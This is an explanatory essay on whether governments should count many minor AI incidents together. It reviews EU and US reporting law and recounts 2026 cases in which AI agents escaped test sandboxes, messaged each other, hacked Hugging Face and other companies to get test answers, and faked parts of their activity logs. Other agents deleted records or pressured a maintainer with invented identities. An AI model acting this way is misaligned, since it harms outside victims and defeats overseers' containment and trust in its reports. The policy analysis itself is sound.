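# When a Series of Tolerable AI Incidents Should Trigger Regulatory or Diplomatic Action

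## What a cumulative trigger is, and the AI incidents of 2026 that raised the question

Governments usually judge accidents and attacks one at a time, and act when an event reaches a level of seriousness set by law or long habit. Under a cumulative trigger, they also act when several events, none serious enough alone, are serious enough together. Whether AI needs such a rule became a practical question during 2026, when AI companies, a British government laboratory and several news organisations disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents had entered, or tried to enter, computers that belonged to outsiders. (An AI agent is a language model that software allows to act by itself over many steps, such as running commands, opening web pages and writing files.) Most of these cases did little known damage. Taken one by one, few would have prompted a regulator to act, let alone a foreign ministry.

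### Definitions

An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent copying a company's customer list is an incident, while an attempt blocked by a password is a near miss. A *tolerable incident* falls below the level at which a government would act on that incident alone, though the victim may still have lost data, money or a week's work.

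That level varies by jurisdiction. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judged that no agent breakout had clearly met the threshold for mandatory reporting under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Yet the European Union's AI Office opened an investigation on the basis of one of those breakouts alone, the intrusion at Hugging Face described below.

A *single-event threshold* calls for action only when one incident is serious enough by itself. A *cumulative trigger* calls for action when several incidents, taken together, pass a set level. British traffic law has both. A court will normally ban a driver after one conviction for drink-driving. A speeding offence usually brings three penalty points and no ban, but a driver who collects twelve points within three years normally loses the licence for at least six months. The reasoning is that repeated offences can show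 that a driver is dangerous even when no single offence would. The three years are the *time window*, the period within which events must occur to count together.

The word "escalation" has two meanings. Engineers and civil servants use it for passing a matter to someone with more authority, as when OpenAI promises its staff clearer rules on when to escalate a concern. Diplomats and soldiers use it for a conflict that is getting worse. A cumulative trigger is escalation in the first sense, because it requires a more senior person to look at the matter after, say, the fifth small event. Whether that also worsens a conflict depends on what the senior person then does. Someone who objects that counting minor events is "escalatory" may be confusing the two meanings.

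### From Hugging Face to the United Nations

The series became public on 16 July 2026 with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had detected an autonomous AI system inside part of its production infrastructure. The system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose system it was.

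OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own, and gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had been testing the hacking skills of several models, with some of its usual safeguards off, inside *sandboxes*, isolated computers that are supposed to keep a model's actions away from the outside world. The agents got past that isolation, found ways to leave messages for one another, and searched outside services for the answers to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. Some private test data ended up in a public dataset. On the way, the agents had also taken over part of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm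 only on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

For cumulative triggers, the weeks before the intrusion matter more than the intrusion itself. According to OpenAI's chronology, an agent left the first stray message on 12 May, and another gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In late June agents obtained administrator rights over an internal software service, and on 4 July their activity knocked that service offline. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and fixed the vulnerability it knew about, and the tests resumed once the service was back. The managers who handled the outage did not realize that agents had been communicating through the service for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or did not act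 on, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI had a run of minor events, dealt with each separately or not at all, and then had a major one, which is the pattern a cumulative trigger is supposed to catch. However, a company that runs agents on this scale will see a great many small anomalies, and the ones that came before a disaster stand out only afterwards. Outside checking was also limited for the earlier events, where it would help most. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. For May and June the public has OpenAI's own account, which outside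 advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike helped the company to check.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to review some 141,000 of its own test runs. The review began on 23 July, and within a day staff had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. They began notifying the victims on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials from a security company's scanner to go further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke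 into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed anything, and if victims do not notice, any count of such incidents depends on how thoroughly developers search for them.

In a later assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case that its first search had missed, from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at its target. In July, Anthropic had called the cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, since one outside partner had built all the tests and a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. In September, it judged that the models had acted recklessly and had been biased in reading the evidence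 as showing that the outside world was simulated. Anthropic had now classified the original three break-ins in two different ways, which is awkward for any rule that groups incidents by cause.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case in the same weeks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI had deliberately provided the internet connection, so no agent had escaped, and it found no evidence of real-world harm,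 though a few actions had limited effects. On the definitions above, these were mostly near misses rather than incidents, but AISI adds that several would have succeeded if a person had not been alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 August, the same day a second testing organisation reported cases of its own.

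The evidence on Meta and Google is thinner. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that Meta made a disclosure after OpenAI and Anthropic did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that collects press reports, dates the reports about Meta to August and describes a Meta model that passed through a badly configured sandbox into another company's systems. That is enough detail to classify the event as an intrusion, but not enough to grade it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

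Politicians were already considering the cases together, although no rule required it. By 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was treating the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British testers as one series, and lawmakers from both major US parties were calling for new scrutiny of the industry.

In September the list of targets grew to include governments. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had misbehaved on American government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Parekh reports attempts to break into these sites but no stolen data. The agents had also breached an Australian government health statistics portal, a case with its own diplomatic history. Outside researchers found that between April and June OpenAI agents had sent more than 16,000 requests to a data hub of the United Nations trade body and bypassed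 a filter meant to block them. A Stanford security expert called this borderline hacking and very aggressive scraping. Other incidents caused modest harm. Agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites, and earlier in the year they had caused a shutdown at RubyGems, a service for programmers. On 20 September an agent again found a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run two and a half hours later.

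The time that passed before the public knew varied a good deal.

| Episode | Time until the public knew | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 3 days after the intrusion ended (from the victim), 8 days (from OpenAI) | Confirmed intrusion |
| Anthropic, first three cases | 3 to 4 months for the earliest; 6 days after discovery | Confirmed intrusions |
| Anthropic, fourth case | 7 to 8 months | Confirmed intrusion |
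| AISI test runs | 7 days after discovery | Failed attempts with limited side effects |
| Google, three companies | Nearly 2 months | Reported intrusions |
| United Nations data hub | About 3 months after the period studied | Filter bypassed; arguably scraping |

In these cases, Anthropic and AISI acted quickly once they knew what had happened, but Anthropic took months to find out. A law that punishes slow reporting addresses only the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it.

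### Tens of thousands of episodes

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), the total covers both real use and internal testing, and includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the incidents come from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving. Most are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. The story's sources expected the number to grow.

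A large number of tests can easily produce a large total. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of certain test runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic designed those tests so that the model could not finish its task without escaping, so the rate cannot be used as an estimate for ordinary use. An attempt inside a sandbox that holds is also a test result, and hardly even a near miss.

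The confirmed and reported intrusions described above affected roughly a dozen organisations, leaving aside the other machines that ran Mythos 5's package. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, according to ITWeb. These two counts differ from each other, and from the count in the tens of thousands, because the people who compiled them were counting different things. A trigger set at one hundred events would be far from reached on the first two counts and far exceeded on the third.

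### The parts of a cumulative trigger

A penalty-points system for drivers works because legislators settled its details in advance. The list of offences is fixed, and points are added up on a single licence over three years, with a limit of twelve. Speeding is an offence whatever the driver intended, and the court's response to a driver who reaches the limit is already set. None of these details is settled for AI incidents, and the cases of 2026 show where the difficulties lie.

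The first is the *event*, the unit being counted. AISI's case could be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or a single incident, though AISI says the 19 actions "were not separate incidents". The unit can also change between sources. Parekh counts 53 leaked ChatGPT images, which ITWeb reports as 53 cases. Someone also has to decide whether near misses and red-team results count.

A cumulative trigger also depends on how officials group incidents. A *cluster* is a group of incidents that officials assess together because they share a cause, an actor or a pattern, and the same incidents can be clustered in several ways. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has one entry for Anthropic's three break-ins, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), and another that joins events at three companies, OECD's *AI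 Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). Officials could equally group incidents by model, since Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's cases and AISI's, or by the contractor whose tests were faulty. The grouping also depends on how the time window is measured. Anthropic's January break-in came to light in September, so a six-month window based on dates of occurrence would separate it from the July cases, while one based on dates of disclosure would put them together. Disclosure dates also bunch together because Anthropic searched for incidents in response to OpenAI's disclosure, so part of the summer's surge came from increased searching.

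The *threshold* may be a plain count, a score weighted by severity, or a rate. A rate requires a measure of *exposure*, the amount of use or testing in which incidents could have occurred, and a *baseline*, the rate expected when nothing has changed. Without these, a company that doubles its testing may look twice as dangerous and cause a *false alarm*, in which the threshold is crossed although the underlying danger has not risen.

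*Intent* is harder to handle here than in traffic law. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No employee ordered the intrusion, but the agents pursued a goal for days, which does not happen in an ordinary accident such as a software crash. This is called an *unintended agent act*, a goal-directed act by an AI system that no person ordered or wanted. A rule has to specify whether such acts count as much as deliberate attacks, as little as accidents, or something in between. It also has to settle *attribution*, the assignment of an act to a state, a company or a person. In AISI's case, the possibilities are the institute that ran the test and the companies that built the models.

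The last part is the *response*, which could be anything from a request for a company's logs to an order to stop training or a formal protest to another government. In practice, officials would have to choose the response before they set the threshold. If a false alarm would only give a company an afternoon of paperwork, the threshold can be low, perhaps the third or fourth minor event. Halting a training run or summoning an ambassador requires much better evidence that the danger has grown.

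## How current AI laws treat repeated incidents

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States apply their thresholds to single events, so earlier small incidents do not make a later one reportable. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both assess incidents only individually. They expect such rules to miss harm that builds up over many events, such as large-scale manipulation. Still, a few provisions, most of them European, leave room for repetition to count.

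These are duties to report incidents, which is about the mildest response a trigger can require. Stronger responses depend on these reports, though, because officials cannot add up incidents that nobody has reported.

### One incident or several

The OECD has the broadest definition of an AI incident, but it is not law. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to one of several listed harms. Under this definition, the stray messages inside OpenAI in May, the outage of 4 July and the intrusion at Hugging Face a week later could all be parts of one incident. But the definition does not specify how closely the parts must be connected, or when a series becomes serious enough to act on.

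*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that the EU, California and New York all define a narrow class of grave incidents but leave "incident" itself undefined. It lists as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If a faulty model update injured patients in ten hospitals, a regulator trying to meet a high threshold would treat the injuries as a single incident, while the developer's lawyers would argue that there were ten, each too small to meet it.

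### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

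The definition covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses. One badly hurt person is enough to meet it. The threshold for property damage is higher, and the definition has no rule for adding modest losses at ten companies into one serious loss.

Two articles require providers to report incidents that meet this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes AI used in critical infrastructure. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These developers must keep records of serious incidents and inform the AI Office of them "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

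Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises these as a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the company has resolved the incident.

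The Act contains one rule that groups separate events. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) mentions that providers must report "widespread infringements" as well as serious incidents. Under Article 3(61), one form of widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests and occurs concurrently in at least three member states. The same operator must be responsible, and the cases must have common features, such as the same unlawful practice. The provider must report the infringement within two days. A string of break-ins in one country over six months would not qualify, but European legislators could write another rule that, like this one, groups incidents by operator, common features and timing.

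Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime. A provider that does this well should notice a small fault that keeps recurring, and may have to correct it, but must report it only if it causes one of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

The Code goes a little further than the AI Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Code mentions near misses three times, while the Act never mentions them. Under Measure 1.3, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the same evidence is a ground for updating the report on a particular model, and Measure 2.1 requires companies to use it when they identify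 risks. These measures are the closest the current rules come to a cumulative trigger for tolerable incidents. However, the Code does not specify how many near misses are enough or over what period. The company judges when the evidence is sufficient, and the result is an internal review.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow at the beginning of 2027. All three require developers of *frontier models*, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three define it identically. It has four categories:

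1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
2. harm resulting from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
3. a death or physical injury that happens because someone has lost control of a frontier model
4. deception by a frontier model to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

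The second and fourth categories depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which does not allow harms from separate incidents to be added together. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve particular conduct by the model: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or evasion of its developer's or user's control. The unsupervised intrusions of 2026 resemble the conduct on this list but fall far short of the casualty and damage thresholds.

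Legislators in both California and New York considered broader definitions of an incident than the ones they adopted. A California Assembly committee analysis (2025) lists an amendment to SB 53 that narrowed certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. New York's original text set a higher casualty figure, 100 deaths or serious injuries, but did not require that anyone had been hurt. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, it covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's definition instead.

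California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have counted some repeated incidents together. It covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. Ten attacks on power companies costing $60 million each would together have met that threshold. They would not meet SB 53's, because they total less than $1 billion and the damage must come from a single incident. But the word "series" appeared only in SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure, so the bill had no general rule for adding up incidents.

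SB 53 requires some reporting that could help officials spot a pattern. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will omit smaller incidents because it will cover only those that individually met the threshold.

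The reporting deadlines vary more than the American definitions do. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines for Article 73 and SB 53, and Fischer and Presta give those for New York and Illinois. Article 73 will take practical effect late because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

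| Rule | Date of effect | Deadline for the first report | Where repetition could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Near misses, under the Code |
| AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Widespread infringements; lifetime monitoring |
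| SB 53 (California) | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Risk summaries; yearly totals |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Same incident definition as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours | Same incident definition as SB 53 |

### Ten incidents with six injuries each

Suppose a frontier model causes ten related incidents within two months, each seriously injuring six people. Together they injure 60 people, but they would not meet California's catastrophic-risk threshold because no single incident injures more than 50. Under a cumulative rule with the same threshold, the ninth incident would cross it by bringing the total to 54.

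SB 53 does not define "incident", so a lawyer for the state could argue that ten events with one cause are a single incident. She could also argue that "arising from a single incident" applies only to the property damage mentioned just before it, not to injuries. This second argument is weak, because the same phrase goes on to list the conduct by the model that makes a risk catastrophic, and the legislature is very unlikely to have meant that list to apply only to property damage.

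The ten incidents may be reportable anyway. If each happened because the developer lost control of the model, all ten fall under the third category, which requires only a single bodily injury. California would receive ten reports, each due within 15 days, and its officials could see the pattern without any rule on aggregation. The same applies to injuries that result from stolen weights.

The cause could instead be a model that is fully under its developer's control but gives hospital staff wrong doses, seriously harming six patients each time. Nobody has lost control of the model or stolen its weights, and it has not deceived its developer. None of the four categories clearly applies, even after a hundred such incidents. In the EU, each incident could count as serious even if it harmed only one patient, provided the system or model falls under one of the two reporting duties. For physical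 injury, the lack of a cumulative rule therefore matters more in the three American states than in the EU.

If the ten incidents are break-ins that injure nobody and cause modest losses, the difference mostly disappears. California's first three categories would not apply, and in Europe the case would depend on whether each loss was "serious". Most of the 2026 incidents were of this kind.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

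The intrusion probably did not have to be reported in the United States. It injured nobody and did limited damage, so only California's fourth category, on deception, could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by getting past its restrictions to obtain stolen answers, though the agents may also have simply used every available means to solve the task. The category also requires that the behavior occur outside a test designed to elicit it. That element is arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in isolation, not to elicit an attack on a real company. They find "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy, because one intrusion with little damage is far from mass casualties.

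Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, and California's officials also reached their view before OpenAI and METR published their findings. On 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported METR's finding that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The catastrophic risk part of the definition remains difficult to meet, whatever the logs contained. Fischer and Presta, writing after most of the year's disclosures, still concluded that no breakout had clearly met the American definition.

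Repetition might help establish that last element. The fourth category requires conduct that demonstrates an increased risk, and its wording does not forbid a regulator from considering earlier deceptive episodes when assessing a new one. A tenth episode could therefore demonstrate an increased risk that the first did not. The single-incident floor would still apply to the feared catastrophe, but the evidence of risk might come from several incidents. No court or agency appears to have tested this reading.

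Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. His claim is plausible, though he has an interest in making it because he is running for Congress and the veto was a defeat for him. Besides the clause on cyberattacks, SB 1047 had a reporting duty for safety incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. This duty did not require deception or an injury, but the state would still have had to show the increase in risk.

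Lawyers disagree more openly about EU law. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the intrusion was reportable under the AI Act, although future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it, since it led to none of the four harms in that definition. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta add that this guidance is not binding. The Act's definition does not name such breaches, but the Code, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

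The other dispute is over whether the reporting rules cover incidents that occur during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the intrusion therefore likely falls outside the rules. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers have raised the same objection to the AI Office's inquiries. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released, and The Next Web notes that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. One possible answer is that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI had meant its test to be sealed off from the real world. Another is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part, which weakens the objection if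 that model was already on the market in Europe.

The testing exemption is a bigger problem for a cumulative trigger than the definition of harm is. Most of the intrusions disclosed in 2026 happened during tests. If the exemption applies to those intrusions, none of them count toward the trigger, however many there are.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, and Commission officials said that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This proves little about whether the law required them to, because OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, which Hennis could not fit into any of the four harms. He suggests that the Code made filing easier, because its signatories recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

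The minor events in the weeks before the intrusion are a clearer case. As far as is known, they harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and these laws probably would not have required the company to report them, separately or together.

### The dispute over one system and one occurrence

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 covers incidents too narrowly, because it assumes a single AI system, a single occurrence and a simple line from cause to effect. They want the guidance to explicitly cover cumulative harm from multiple occurrences and to let outsiders and whistleblowers report incidents.

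Their examples support the point about several systems better than the point about several occurrences. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within minutes, but an official could easily treat that as one event. German fuel prices are a better example for cumulative triggers, because no single price change was an incident. Pricing algorithms at competing sellers responded to each other, and prices rose without any agreement. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its operation into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude, which shows that harm can be invisible in each step. But Claude is a general-purpose model, so Article 55 is a more obvious place to address this than guidance on high-risk systems.

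The draft also covers patterns to a limited extent. One of its examples of a rights infringement is a system that "frequently" misidentifies people, which implies repeated errors. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" leaves room for causes that involve several systems.

It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version of the guidance. It published the draft on 26 September 2025 and consulted on it until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become binding in August 2026, but such guidelines interpret the law and do not bind the courts. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, the Commission has time to change the text.

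Defenders of narrow definitions have two replies. The first is that companies and regulators both need clear terms. Companies need to know in advance what they must report, particularly since failure to report under the AI Act can cost them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Latham & Watkins point out. For regulators, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such definitions determine whether anything is enforceable. It notes that the United States had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident four years after passing a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The second reply is that broad definitions could produce too many reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident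 at an AI company reportable. Gomez and colleagues, who favour counting patterns, accept that too broad a definition could overwhelm the people who have to respond.

The argument from certainty would be more convincing if the current definitions were clear. DLA Piper (2025) describes many terms in Article 3(49) as undefined or vague. California's fourth category requires a company to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk had increased. Arnold and Llerena say these things often cannot be known without the information that a report is supposed to provide. A rule such as "report the fifth unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer within six months" would be easier to apply than either definition, even if the number five is somewhat arbitrary.

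Volume is a stronger argument against requiring a separate report on every near miss. Tens of thousands of episodes are now under investigation, which suggests that such a duty would overwhelm a small state office. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* nonetheless recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Whether that is workable depends largely on the form of the reports. Arnold and Llerena propose periodic reporting for events that do not need an urgent response, and would let companies anonymise and combine their reports. For example, a developer could send a regulator a quarterly count of unauthorised actions by its agents, with full reports only on the worst. The regulator could then add up the quarterly counts without reading thousands of forms.

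## Two reasons to add minor incidents together: total harm and early warning

People who want governments to count minor AI incidents together give two reasons, often together. The incidents may do a lot of damage in total even though each does little, and they may be warnings of something worse. These arguments need different evidence, and one can hold where the other fails. If a faulty shopping assistant costs each of ten thousand people €100, the total loss is €1 million, whether or not anything worse follows. An agent that gains administrator rights over a test server and does nothing with them has harmed nobody, but its developer has reason to worry about the next test. Near misses like this add nothing to total harm, but they may be the most useful incidents to count for early warning.

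### Small harms that add up

The best AI example of the total-harm argument began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. One such picture can devastate the person in it, but no government would ordinarily raise one picture with a company, let alone with another state.

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, while the other five leading sites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital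 Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The figure of 6,700 an hour was an average for one day, though some sources, including *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026), give it as a peak. The nonprofit's total works out at more than 11,000 an hour over the eleven days, so either the peak was higher than 6,700 or the two counts defined a sexualised image differently. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations without waiting for anyone to reconcile the numbers, and X restricted the feature on 14 January.

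Adding the images together works well in this case because one company ran the product, every image did the same kind of harm, and a single change to the software could stop most of them. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records the whole episode as one incident, which is reasonable. An official who took that view would not need a cumulative trigger, since releasing an image tool with so few limits was arguably a single serious event.

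Even here, total harm is hard to calculate. Gomez and her co-authors assessed ten incidents against eight criteria for escalation, using a five-level severity scale on which level 4 is the threshold for escalation. They suggest that one Grok image might score 2 or 3, and the millions together 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, the Grok case did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no method for combining them. This seems inconsistent with their conclusion that the case should be escalated on severity. Totaling harm requires a way to combine different kinds of harm, such as humiliation, distress and lost income, as well as a way to add harm across victims.

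OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* put the first group at 560,000 people. The same arithmetic puts the second at 1.2 million. Some people are in both groups.

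These figures count people in distress, and nobody knows how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Some were ill before they used it, and it may have saved a few lives. The estimates are also uncertain because, as OpenAI points out, even a good test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A total of harm should count the people whom a bad reply made worse. OpenAI says an update cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent, but without the starting figure we can't work out how many people that represents.

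Gomez and colleagues call distress of this kind a *standing condition*, an ongoing harm spread thinly over a large population, with no start date and no single incident to isolate. A trigger that counts events does not work for such a harm. Half a million people a week would exceed almost any threshold, so the trigger would always be active, and if officials raised the threshold to stop that, it would never activate again.

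They propose a remedy from banking. A bank always loses some money to fraud, so its managers set a tolerance and escalate when losses exceed it. For AI, the signal would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. They cite an analysis by Anthropic of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found severe potential to undermine a user's judgement or control in fewer than one in a thousand interactions, though that share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. A tolerance would detect this growth, but it would depend on consistent measurement, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. A company that retrains its detection software could trigger or prevent escalation without any change in its users.

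### Accumulation as a path to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applies the idea of accumulation to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Most writing about AI describes this risk as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's capacity to recover, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes it to collapse.

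Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have wrecked public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, household devices are full of security flaws, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already fragile markets crash, disinformation worsens the riots that follow, and governments are too busy at home to help one another.

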